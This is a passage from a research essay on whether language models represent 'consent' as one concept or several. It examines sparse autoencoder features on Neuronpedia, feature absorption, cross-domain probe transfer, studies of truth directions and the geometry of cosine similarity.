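$$\text{specificity} = \frac{556}{556 + 0} = 1, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{0}{0 + 556} = 0, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{0 + 556}{1112} = 0.5$$

A dictionary that picks features at random would come very close to this, since two picks from 24,576 features match about once in 24,576 attempts. The paper calculates a far smaller chance, but the conclusion is the same. The F1 score has the opposite weakness, because a dictionary that gives the same feature every time scores 0.67 (recall of 1, precision of 0.5) without distinguishing anything.

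The table compares these two useless dictionaries with three that other researchers had published:

| Dictionary | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never repeats a feature | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Never changes the feature | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

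Only the GPT-2 dictionary does clearly better than chance. Even in that dictionary, the strongest feature stays the same in 62% of pairs where the meaning changes. The Gemma result matters for "consent" because several of the consent features discussed below come from dictionaries for the same model.

Larger dictionaries did somewhat better. For layer 4 of GPT-2 Small, accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.67 as the number of features grew from 8 to 64 times the number of values in the vector, then slipped to 0.66 at 128 times. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that the gain levels off at around 64 times. But the drop is about ten pairs, which could easily be noise, and at layer 6 accuracy was still rising at 128 times. The dictionaries were also trained on the same collection of sentences that supplies the test pairs, so accuracy may be lower on other text.

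ReLU had the highest F1 score, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK. ReLU's lead is solid, at 0.76 against 0.67 for the best version of JumpReLU with a learned threshold, but the order of the other two is doubtful. That JumpReLU dictionary had a recall of 0.995 and a precision of 0.50, almost exactly what a dictionary would score if it never changed the feature. TopK with 384 active features had a slightly lower F1 score, at 0.66, but its precision of 0.69 and recall of 0.62 imply an accuracy of about 0.67, against 0.50 for JumpReLU. At layer 6, one version of TopK also had a higher F1 score than JumpReLU.

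The dictionaries also differed in sparsity. The ReLU version used an average of 531 features per token and the JumpReLU versions used more than 700, which is hardly a short description of a vector of only 768 numbers.

Specificity rose from about layer 6 of GPT-2's 12 layers, which Minegishi and colleagues take as a sign that deeper layers separate the meanings better. This would fit the growing influence of context that other studies measured with distances between whole vectors. But the rebuilding error and the number of active features also rose in the deeper layers, and a worse dictionary can gain specificity because its features change more often whether or not the meaning does. The ReLU dictionary's recall fell from 0.90 to 0.81 between layers 4 and 6. Features from attention had the highest specificity in layer 4, but that result needs the same caution. Their F1 score was lower than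 that of features from the other components, so they also changed more often when the meaning stayed the same.

The strongest feature may also have nothing to do with the word's meaning, as the paper acknowledges. For "ball" in the sense of a formal dance, the strongest feature raised the scores of "oons", "istics" and "oon". These are the ends of "balloons", "ballistics" and "balloon", so the feature seems to respond to "ball" as the start of a longer word. A similar feature for "consent" would probably be strongest in all four domains and could be mistaken for a single concept. Comparing the complete lists of active features is safer than comparing only the strongest.

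### Consent features on Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia is a website with a page for each feature in many published dictionaries. A typical page has a short label, which a language model usually writes after reading texts where the feature is strong. It also lists the feature's *output words*, the tokens whose scores would rise most if the model used the feature's direction for its prediction. The *activation density* is the share of tokens in a large sample of text on which the feature is active at all.

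Feature 4648 at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small shows why a label is not enough to tell what a feature responds to. Neuronpedia describes it as "references to age restrictions and legal definitions related to consent". Its density is 2.451%, meaning that it activates on about one token in 41, or roughly every other sentence. Ordinary web text mentions the age of consent far less often. A feature at layer 7 of the same model, labeled "references to the concept of 'consent'", has a density of 0.024% on Neuronpedia, about a hundred times lower, in a sample of the same size from the same source.

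The output words fit the feature's density better than they fit its label. They include "puberty", "marry", "lesbian", "virgin", "Caucasian" and "cigarette", but not "consent". The feature may respond weakly to many facts about people, such as their age or marital status, and strongly only to passages about legal ages. If so, a labeler that reads only the strongest examples would describe them correctly but miss most of the feature's activity. To check this, a researcher would have to read some texts where the feature is weakly active.

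Newer models have features with labels for each of the four domains:

| Domain in the label | Model and layer | Label (shortened) | Density | Output words | Page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 19 | Informed consent | 0.023% | getName, Sach, yum | Neuronpedia 117857 |
| Sex | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 11 | Sexual consent and assault | 0.026% | Virginia, Wohn, istra | Neuronpedia 89416 |
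| Contracts | Gemma-2-2B, 24 | User agreements and consent regarding policies | 0.411% | hereby, agrees, acknowledge | Neuronpedia 15552 |
| Data protection | Gemma-2-2B, 24 | User consent and privacy information | 0.224% | cookies, tracking | Neuronpedia 2049 |
| None | Llama-3.1-8B, 22 | Consent in various contexts | 0.029% | consent, opt, informed | Neuronpedia 4952 |

The first four rows are weak evidence for a family of separate features because they come from two models and three layers. Only the contract and data-protection features belong to the same dictionary, so the labels show two features coexisting only for that pair.

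Even these two features may not be about consent. The contract feature raises the scores of "hereby", "agrees" and "understands", which are typical of written agreements. The data-protection feature has two other automatic labels, "cookies or data usage" and "website cookies and data", and neither includes the word "consent". Nine of its top ten output words are spellings of "cookie", and the other is "tracking". It might be just as active in a sentence about how browsers store cookies. At layer 21 of a Gemma dictionary, Neuronpedia has a feature whose output words include "privacy", "GDPR" and "processing", but not "consent".

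The feature for sexual consent is similarly ambiguous. A second labeling model described it as responding mainly to terms for sexual acts, such as "sexual", "activity" and "encounter". Under that description, it would be active in a love scene where consent never comes up. Conversely, searching only the labels for "consent" can miss a relevant feature. Neuronpedia labels a feature at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B as concerning sexual violence, but its highest output word is "consent", ahead of "Assault" and "battery".

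Several features for medical consent may track a stock phrase. Neuronpedia lists "written informed consent", a phrase medical papers often repeat, for a feature of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It also lists a feature in layer 1 of Gemma-2-9B with a label about ethical approval and informed consent. The model has had little chance to process the rest of the sentence by that layer, so the feature most likely depends on the neighboring words.

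The output words of the medical and sexual features are unrelated to the features' labels, so they don't support those labels. They don't prove the labels wrong either, because a feature in the middle of the network can affect what later layers compute without pushing directly toward any word. The main way to check the labels is to read the texts on which the features are active.

General consent features appear in several models too. The one at layer 22 of Llama-3.1-8B raises "opt", which suggests opting in or out, and "informed", which suggests medicine or research, so it may cover at least two domains. The general feature at layer 7 of GPT-2 Small seems to have a counterpart at layer 5, since they share eight of their ten highest output words or word pieces, including "consent", "decree" and "authorizing". Two of Neuronpedia's automatic labels for the layer 5 feature, "phrases related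 to legal consent" and "references to consent in various contexts", would count toward different hypotheses.

Some features that seem general may respond to spelling. Neuronpedia labels one feature of Gemma-2B-IT, an older Gemma model, "references to consent and consensual interactions", but the feature's highest output words are "CONS" and "Consensus", and "Consent" ranks fourth. A committee's consensus has little to do with a patient's consent to surgery. A feature of Gemma-2-27B has two labels on Neuronpedia, one about consent as a topic and the other about the root "consens", as in "consensual".

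None of these labels distinguishes valid from invalid consent. The closest is "disregard consent", Neuronpedia's label for a feature at layer 50 of Gemma 3 27B. The feature comes from a *transcoder*, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but is trained to approximate one step of the model's computation rather than reconstruct a vector. The feature's output words include words for "a" in German, Tagalog and Chinese, which have no obvious connection to consent. Disregarding consent also differs from invalid consent, since someone who ignores a refusal has no consent at all.

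The published features therefore show that dictionaries contain both general and domain-specific features whose labels mention consent, but not that a model has four separate representations of consent. To show that, one would have to run the same sentences through one dictionary and find features that are active on "consent" in one domain but inactive on it in the other three and on "opinion".

### When a dictionary divides one variable into several

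Even such a result could mislead, because the number of features depends partly on the dictionary's size. In *feature splitting*, a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mathematics feature that splits into features for topics such as algebra and geometry. For the same layer of the same model, a dictionary of 16,000 features might have one feature for consent, and a dictionary of a million might have four.

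The directions of the four features can help to tell whether they came from one variable. Suppose the model uses a common direction $p$ for consent and adds a direction $c_i$ for each domain, all perpendicular and of length 1. If the larger dictionary learns one combined feature for each domain, its directions are $d_i = (p + c_i)/\sqrt{2}$. For any two of them,

$$\cos(d_1, d_2) = \frac{(p + c_1) \cdot (p + c_2)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

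Four unrelated directions would have a cosine of about 0. The average of the four combined directions has a cosine of 0.89 with $p$, so the shared variable is still easy to recover. However, $p$ might represent only the word "consent" or legal language in general, so this test also needs the controls with other words and other topics.

*Absorption* is harder to notice. A general feature fails to activate in some of the cases it should cover, and a more specific feature activates in its place. Chanin and colleagues trace this to the penalty on feature strengths. In the example above, a medical case has the vector $p + c_1$. Two separate features, one for consent and one for medicine, rebuild it with strengths of 1 and 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single combined feature rebuilds it equally well with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favors switching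 off the general feature whenever the combined one is active.

They confirmed this with artificial data for which they knew the right answer. They built vectors from four perpendicular directions and trained a dictionary with exactly four features. When the directions occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four. The researchers then let the second direction occur only together with the first. After this change, the first feature did not activate whenever the second was active, and the second feature's direction became a mixture of the first two directions. The other two features stayed correct.

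The same thing happened in real dictionaries. At layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, one feature looked like a detector for words that start with S. It worked fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short", where a separate feature for that word activated instead. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with that of a probe for S-words, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. When Chanin and colleagues switched features off one by one, the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on whether the model could name the word's first letter.

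"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model dictionary tested, including hundreds of published ones. Changing a dictionary's size or sparsity was not enough to prevent it. On the first-letter task, linear probes outperformed the best single features from every dictionary.

A general "consent" feature might be active in text about leases, cookies and sex but not surgery, because a feature for "informed consent" has absorbed it there. A researcher would then see one feature for three domains and what looks like a separate one for medicine. If every domain had its own combined feature, the general feature might never be active, and the researcher would see only a family of domain-specific features. In both cases, the model could still use a single direction for consent in every domain.

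Absorption is much harder to check for consent than for spelling, because anyone can verify that "short" starts with S, but nobody has a list of the cases in which a consent feature should be active. A probe can partly substitute for that list. The researcher trains one to detect sentences that describe someone giving consent, then looks for sentences that the probe scores highly but in which the general consent feature is inactive. If a medical feature is active in exactly those sentences and its direction partly aligns with the probe's, absorption is the likely explanation.

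Another check is *k-sparse probing*, in which a probe may use only the $k$ most useful features. Chanin and colleagues raised $k$ from 1 to 15. Suppose a probe for consent needs only one feature in three domains but needs a second in medicine. Suppose also that an ordinary probe, trained on the whole vector without the medical cases, works in medicine. The single feature's failure in medicine would then come from the dictionary rather than the model.

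### Broad moral concepts and their narrower features

The closest comparable work on a value concept is about morality in general. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, January 2026) studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It used Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with no separate category for consent.

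For each foundation, such as care or fairness, the researchers averaged the model's vectors at the last token of about 200 short scenarios. They subtracted the average for scenarios that break a social convention but not a moral rule, which gave a direction for that foundation. In four of the models, they searched published dictionaries for the ten features closest to each direction. GPT-5.1 described each feature from the web passages where it was strongest, and people checked the descriptions.

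The broad concepts broke down into narrower features. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, the features for care formed one cluster about physical suffering and another about emotional distress. These clusters could reflect how the model organizes care, but feature splitting would also produce them. Yu and colleagues interpret the separate foundation directions as computational support for the view that morality has several distinct dimensions. The clusters within care don't establish whether care is one concept or two, because a larger or smaller dictionary might divide the features differently.

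Adding the combined directions of the ten narrower features to the model's vectors changed its answers to a questionnaire about the same foundation. In 17 of 20 combinations of model and foundation, the change was larger than when the direction for the whole foundation was added. A model can therefore have both narrow features and a usable broad direction. Likewise, separate features for a patient's consent and a tenant's consent would not rule out a direction common to both.

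It is less clear how well the broad directions work. The researchers tested them on Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation. All five directions met the paper's weak minimum standard for separating relevant posts from the rest in all seven base models, which were not trained as assistants. The standard required only that a post with the foundation score higher than one without it somewhat more than 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and the paper used the best layer for each case.

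The depth at which the features most closely matched the foundations also varied between models. In both Llama models, the match was closest around layers 15 to 19, roughly the middle of the network. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had its closest matches in the early and late layers, and Qwen3-30B had a large peak in the final layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct differ even though their dictionaries come from the same researcher, Andy Arditi, which makes it less likely that different dictionaries caused the variation.

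The base Llama model's features best matched fairness and loyalty, while the assistant version's best matched care and sanctity. Yu and colleagues attribute the shift to the additional training, but this comparison is weaker because the two versions' dictionaries came from different teams.

The medical and sexual consent features in the table come from Arditi's Llama dictionaries, at layers 19 and 11. If consent features follow the same pattern as those for moral foundations, searching only the middle layers could find them in Llama but miss them in Qwen.

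## Testing whether a judgment learned in one domain transfers to another

A model can have separate sparse features for a patient's informed consent and for sexual consent, and still use a single direction to judge whether either is valid. To test for this, a researcher can train a linear probe to tell valid from invalid consent in medical examples, then apply it unchanged to examples about sex, contracts and data protection. If the probe still tells them apart, the domains share some property that it can detect. That property may be validity, or something simpler, such as the presence of a threat.

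### A table of sixteen scores

The 400 sentences from the crossed design include 50 valid and 50 invalid cases per domain. The researcher saves a vector for each sentence, for example at the final period, then trains one probe per domain and tests each probe in all four domains. Tests within a domain use only held-out base sentences. The researcher should use the layer where the probes do best in their own domains, because choosing the layer with the best transfer would inflate the transfer scores.

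The usual score is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a probe ranks a random valid case above a random invalid one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair the wrong way round scores 0.

AUROC suits this test because it ignores the threshold. Suppose the medical probe puts the threshold for valid consent at 3, and scores valid contracts at 7 and invalid ones at 5. It would classify every contract as valid, so if half of them were valid, its accuracy would be 50%, but its AUROC would be 1. One variable with a different threshold in each domain would produce this result.

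The finished table might look like this, with invented scores:

| Trained on | Tested on medicine | Sex | Contracts | Data protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Sex | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Contracts | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Data protection | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.94 |

If consent were one variable, all sixteen scores would be high, whereas if it were a family of perpendicular directions, only the four scores on the diagonal would be high. The invented scores fall between these two patterns. They fit a function of context in which the direction depends on whether the act touches the body, but they also fit a family in which some directions happen to be similar.

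Small differences in such a table mean little. With 50 valid and 50 invalid test cases, the score of a probe that guesses has a standard deviation of about 0.06, so a score of 0.61 could be due to chance. Sentences that share a base sentence are not independent, which makes the real uncertainty larger. The score of a domain's own probe also affects how to interpret a failure to transfer. If the data-protection probe scored only 0.60 in its own domain, the medical probe's failure there would be weak evidence of a separate representation, because the model might not represent that kind of validity linearly.

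### Leaving out a whole domain

A probe trained only on medical examples can rely on anything that accompanies invalid consent in hospitals, such as signs of confusion. Training on three domains at once favors features that predict invalid consent in all three. The researcher then tests the probe on a fourth domain and repeats the process until each of the four has been left out once. A new domain, such as police searches, is an even better test because it had no influence on the choice of layer, token or wording.

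The three hypotheses predict different results. The scores are again invented:

| Test | One variable | Family | Function of context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train and test in the same domain | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Train in one domain, test in another | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.57 to 0.84 |
| Train in three domains, test in the fourth | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Train in all four, test on police searches | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
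| Compute the direction for police searches from a rule | 0.94 | No rule | 0.93 |

Only the last row tests the function directly. To get the rule, the researcher trains one probe on all the old domains, replacing the fixed direction with $w(c) = w_0 + Mc$. This is ordinary logistic regression on the vector $h$ and its products with the numbers that describe the context. With 4,096-dimensional vectors and three context numbers, the probe has 4 × 4,096 = 16,384 weights, so training it on 400 sentences requires a strong penalty on $M$.

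A rule with three context numbers can fit almost any four directions exactly, so such a fit is little evidence for the rule. Splitting the domains into a dozen narrower contexts, such as leases and phone contracts, would create a test that the rule could fail.

### When the wording transfers by itself

A probe that merely detected the word "shoot" in the sample sentences would score 1 in all sixteen cells.

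Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe with a *floor*, which is the score that simple features of the input can reach without the model. For text, these features are short sequences of letters and words. The *ceiling* is the best score that the full input allows, and the distance between them is the *headroom*:

$$\text{share of headroom} = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

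If a probe scores 0.90 and the ceiling is 1, it recovers 80% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling when the floor is 0.50, but only a third when the floor is 0.85. For the "shoot" sentences, the floor would also be 1, so there would be no gap to recover.

Garg's reanalysis of published probes includes a 2024 study in which Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat. The probes scored 0.94 to 0.98, but a classifier that used only the text of the conversations scored 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal those attributes, just as a researcher writes consent sentences to reveal whether the consent is valid.

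Training on medical cases where threats make consent invalid, and testing on contract cases where delirium does, should lower the score achievable from word cues alone to about 0.5, because the two sets of invalid cases share no word that distinguishes them from valid ones.

This kind of baseline doesn't detect cues that depend on meaning. For example, threats and delirium are both unpleasant, so a probe for unpleasantness would transfer from one to the other. The test set therefore needs unpleasant cases with valid consent, such as a patient who agrees to the removal of a cancerous kidney. It also needs pleasant cases with invalid consent, such as a patient who cheerfully agrees after the surgeon secretly gives her a sedative.

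Asking "Was her consent valid?" after each sentence creates another shortcut, because the probe may detect that the model is about to answer "yes". Half of the questions should ask whether the consent was *invalid*, so that "yes" is no longer correlated with validity.

Perfect transfer does not guarantee that a probe has found the intended property. *Rift* (2026) trained probes to detect lies by Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct about geography, science and history. All six transfer scores between different subjects were 1.000. But each subject had only 12 facts, and the probe trained on geography scored at least 0.965 on science at every layer. High scores in even the earliest layers suggest that the probe may be detecting something simpler than lying.

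### How far a direction for truth generalizes

The closest existing tests concern truth, and the early results were encouraging. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported that language models represent the truth of simple statements along a direction in their activations, and that a probe trained to detect truth in one set of statements also works on others.

Garg checked whether wording could explain this. It could for two sets of statements that compare numbers, where the floor was 0.97 to 0.99. But a text classifier trained on these sets scored 0.49 on statements about Spanish–English translations, while the published probes reached 0.97. So the probes were not detecting a word or phrase that number comparisons and translations have in common.

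Negation was an early problem for truth probes. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. In 2024, Bürger and colleagues explained the failure by identifying two directions in the model's activations, one that tracks truth in general and one whose relation to truth reverses when the statement contains "not".

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that transfer from affirmative to negated statements depends on the layer. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUROC near 0 on statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". The probe probably detected whether the city and the country match. A match makes an affirmative statement true but a negated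 one false, so the probe almost always scored false negated statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both affirmative and negated statements. A consent probe from an early layer might similarly treat "The surgeon did not threaten her" as a threat.

At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, their two directions explained about equal shares of the truth-related variation. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained 38% and the general one about 10%, while in later layers the general direction explained the larger share. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a transition inside the model.

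Their nine tasks also differed in difficulty:

- Factual retrieval: one fact, its negation, or two facts joined by "and".
- Factual counting: for example, whether exactly two of five cities are in Germany.
- Arithmetic: equations with one, two or three operations.

For factual retrieval, probes from different late layers pointed in similar directions, which suggests that the model's direction for truth becomes stable in those layers. The directions were less similar for arithmetic and for counting over longer lists, and transfer was also weaker in these cases. A probe trained to count over two cities scored 0.57 on five cities, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five. However, at layer 25, a probe trained on equations with one operation scored 0.96 on factual retrieval, so the difference between facts and arithmetic does not fully explain where transfer failed. The harder statements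 were also longer, which may account for some of the failures.

Consent cases also differ in difficulty. Recognizing a threat takes one step, while judging a cookie notice under the GDPR can involve checking several conditions. If a probe trained on medical cases fails on data-protection cases, the number of conditions could be the reason. Researchers can check this by including data-protection cases with a single obvious defect.

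Asking the model "Is the following correct?" also changed the probes' directions. For factual retrieval, the probes trained with and without the question were almost perpendicular. With the question, even a probe trained on equations with two operations scored 0.96 on factual retrieval. The question may lead the model to compute a common verdict, or the probes may have detected the "yes" or "no" the model was about to answer. In either case, a test on consent needs to use the same question in all four domains or in none.

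### General and specific directions in the same model

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested more varied kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Four sets of statements covered truth by definition, observations about the world, logic and truth within a fictional story. A fifth set contained examples of ethical and unethical behavior, such as giving a jury correct or incorrect information. Probes transferred well between all five sets. This is encouraging for consent because the ethical examples, like judgments about consent, involve values.

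The same probes did little better than chance (AUROC about 0.55) on *sycophantic lies*, where the model gives up its own answer to a science question to agree with a user who claims expertise. Probes trained on sycophancy did not transfer to the other kinds of truth either.

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, it did well in each of them, about as well as the best separate probes. They conclude that failed transfer between two domains doesn't rule out a general direction, because a probe trained in one domain may not find it.

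The researchers then looked for general and specific directions separately. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the vectors, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this. The first five directions worked across domains. The first one's accuracy ranged from 0.85 for logic to 1.00 for a test in which the model lies about insider trading. After removing the directions that several domains shared, they trained a probe on each domain alone. These probes still worked in their own domain but were close to chance in the others. A model can therefore represent truth in a general way and in several specific ways at once, and the same could be true of consent.

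The separation can also depend on the model's training. Probes for four of the kinds of truth reached 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 in the assistant version. Training a model to refuse sexual requests might likewise make it represent sexual consent less like consent in other domains, so both versions are worth testing.

### Directions for a correct answer

Other studies have tested whether a model represents the correctness of an answer in the same way across tasks. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that it doesn't. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer questions from seven datasets, used another language model to mark the answers and trained a probe for each dataset.

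Transfer depended on how similar the tasks were. Probes for three sets of general-knowledge questions worked on each other's sets, but there was little transfer to or from biology and mathematics. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, though the directions for two of the general-knowledge sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, had a similarity above 0.7. Across all pairs, cosine similarity and transfer had a correlation of 0.59, so cosine similarity explained about 35% of the variation in transfer.

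Probes trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh scored well below a probe trained on the seventh itself. More complicated probes were no better.

Marks and Tegmark's probes classified statements that the researchers had written, while Azizian and colleagues' probes classified the model's own answers. Since a model gets easy questions right more often, a probe trained on its answers may partly detect how easy a question is, and what makes a biology question easy may have little to do with what makes a sum easy. A probe for whether consent is valid in a described situation is closer to the probes in studies of written statements.

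Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, used a simpler method on five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each of 50 multiple-choice questions, they subtracted the average vector of the wrong answers from the vector of the correct one, then averaged the differences to get a direction. They compared the directions for three tests: ARC-Challenge (school science), the biology section of MMLU (an exam collection) and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The cosine similarity between any two directions was at most about 0.31 in every model, and most were below 0.17.

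They then used the ARC direction to choose answers on other tests. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with choosing the answer to which the model gives the highest probability:

| Test | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC itself | +24.3 | +20.3 | +6.3 |
| MMLU biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| MMLU world history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
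| MMLU chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA with its own direction | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |

Armstrong and colleagues argue that the near-perpendicular directions explain where transfer fails. The table only partly supports this. In Gemma, the ARC direction was closer to the TruthfulQA direction (cosine 0.30) than to the biology direction (0.25), but it helped more on biology. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the ARC direction's cosine with the biology direction was below 0.16, yet it added 20.4 points on biology, while the biology direction added nothing. Because the ARC direction worked better on biology than biology's own direction, the low cosine between them is weak evidence that the model represents the two kinds of correctness separately. The biology direction is probably noisy, because MMLU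 supplies only 10 to 30 validation questions per subject.

### Why a low cosine does not rule out a shared part

Suppose the direction for each domain $c$ is a shared part plus a part of its own:

$$w_c = w_0 + u_c$$

Let the parts $u_c$ have the same length and be perpendicular to $w_0$ and to one another. Multiplying the directions for medicine and contracts then leaves only the shared part, $|w_0|^2$. Each direction has a squared length of $|w_0|^2 + |u|^2$, so

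$$\cos(w_{\text{medicine}}, w_{\text{contracts}}) = \frac{|w_0|^2}{|w_0|^2 + |u|^2}$$

If $w_0$ has length 1 and each $u_c$ has length 2, the cosine is 1/5 = 0.2. Many researchers would call these directions nearly perpendicular. But in the average of all four directions, the separate parts mostly cancel. Their sum divided by four has a length of only $2/\sqrt{4} = 1$, so

$$\cos(\bar{w}, w_0) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2}} \approx 0.71$$

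With 40 domains, the cosine would be 0.95. This may be why Liu and colleagues (2024) found that truth probes generalized much better when trained on more than 40 datasets.

How far a cosine of 0.2 is from chance depends on the number of dimensions along which the data vary. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$. That baseline is too low, because Ying and colleagues estimate that their data vary mainly along fewer than 100 dimensions, and random directions in 100 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.1. Probes trained on shuffled labels would give a more realistic baseline for the model in question.

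How well a probe transfers at a cosine of 0.2 depends on how far apart the valid and invalid cases are. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) proves a simple version of this for objects that differ in shape and color. A shape probe trained on red objects works on blue ones to the extent that the shape directions for red and blue objects align.

Valid and invalid contracts might form two round clouds of points whose centers are five standard deviations apart. If the medical direction has a cosine of 0.2 with the line joining the centers, the centers are 0.2 × 5 = 1 standard deviation apart along the medical direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.76. If the centers were ten standard deviations apart, the same cosine would give an AUROC of 0.92.

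The distance in the table is five standard deviations, and the average of several directions stands in for the jointly trained probe. The last column is for four perpendicular directions of equal length.

| | With the shared part | Without a shared part |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between two domains | 0.20 | 0 |
| Train in one domain, test in another | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Train in three domains, test in the fourth | 0.85 | 0.50 |
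| Train in all four, test in one of them | 0.99 | 0.96 |

In the last row, a probe trained on all four domains scores 0.96 in each of them even if they share nothing, because it can add four unrelated directions together. Ying and colleagues' joint probe could be doing the same, so it doesn't prove that sycophantic lies share a variable with other falsehoods. They mention this possibility themselves, because adding their general direction to a smaller Llama model slightly worsened its preference for correct answers, while most of the specific directions slightly improved it. Testing a probe on a domain it wasn't trained on, as in the row above, separates the two columns much better.

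Two of Azizian and colleagues' arguments also look weaker. The best probe they could build from the directions of six datasets did worse on the seventh than the seventh's own probe. But if the directions had the shared part described above, the average of six would have a cosine of only 0.35 with the seventh, so it would also do worse. They also found that adding up the separately trained probes worked about as well as training one on all the datasets together. They take this as a sign that the directions are perpendicular, arguing that overlapping ones would interfere. But directions with a common part would reinforce each other when added, so the result fits a shared part equally well. The poor transfer to unseen datasets remains their best evidence.

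### Other reasons for a low cosine

Noise also lowers cosines. If medicine and contracts had the same direction, but each estimate included a random error twice as long as that direction, the formula above would again give 0.2. To check for this, the researcher can train two medical probes on separate halves of the medical sentences, and do the same for contracts. If the cosine between the two probes is only 0.3 in each domain, then a cosine of 0.2 between medicine and contracts is close to the highest value one could expect. Dividing by the cosine within domains gives a rough corrected estimate of 0.2/0.3 ≈ 0.67. All the probes have to use the same number of training sentences.

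A model may also store the same verdict more than once. Suppose its vector is (1, 1) for valid consent and (−1, −1) for invalid consent in every domain. A probe trained on medical cases might use only the first number, with the direction (1, 0), and a probe trained on contracts might use only the second, with the direction (0, 1). The cosine similarity between these directions is 0, but each probe works perfectly in both domains.

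Ying and colleagues use a version of cosine similarity that handles such cases, the *Mahalanobis cosine*:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test vectors, which records how much each dimension varies and which dimensions vary together. The result equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test sentences. In the example, it is 1. Across Ying and colleagues' pairs of datasets, it explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine. This is not very surprising, because a probe whose scores closely follow those of a good contract probe must also be good on contracts. Calculating it also requires a probe trained on labeled cases from the test domain, so it helps explain a transfer table but can't replace one.

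A researcher who looks only at ordinary cosine can mistake a reversed judgment for an unrelated one. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, a dataset of invented facts, while a probe trained on HaluEval itself scored 0.99. The absolute cosine between the two directions was only 0.08. If the data points formed round clouds, nearly perpendicular directions would give a score close to 0.5. A score of 0.18 means that the probe systematically ranked correct answers below wrong ones, probably because some dimensions vary together.

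### Fifty-five kinds of harm

Like consent, harm is a value concept that covers many different situations, so it is a closer comparison than factual correctness. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each for one kind of harmful request, such as racial hate, employment scams or weapons. Their test accuracy averaged 0.90.

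The study used *singular value decomposition* to see how many dimensions the 55 directions occupy. This method finds the line closest to all of them, then the next best line perpendicular to it, and so on. In every layer but one, a single line accounted for at least 95% of the directions' total squared length. If the directions are equally long and every pair is equally similar, a 95% share implies a cosine of about 0.95 between any two. This looks like strong support for one shared variable, and it contrasts with the low cosines for correct answers.

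The design of the probes may explain much of the agreement. Each of the 55 probes compared ten harmful requests of one kind with the same ten harmless requests from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. All the probes therefore had to learn what distinguishes other text from those ten requests.

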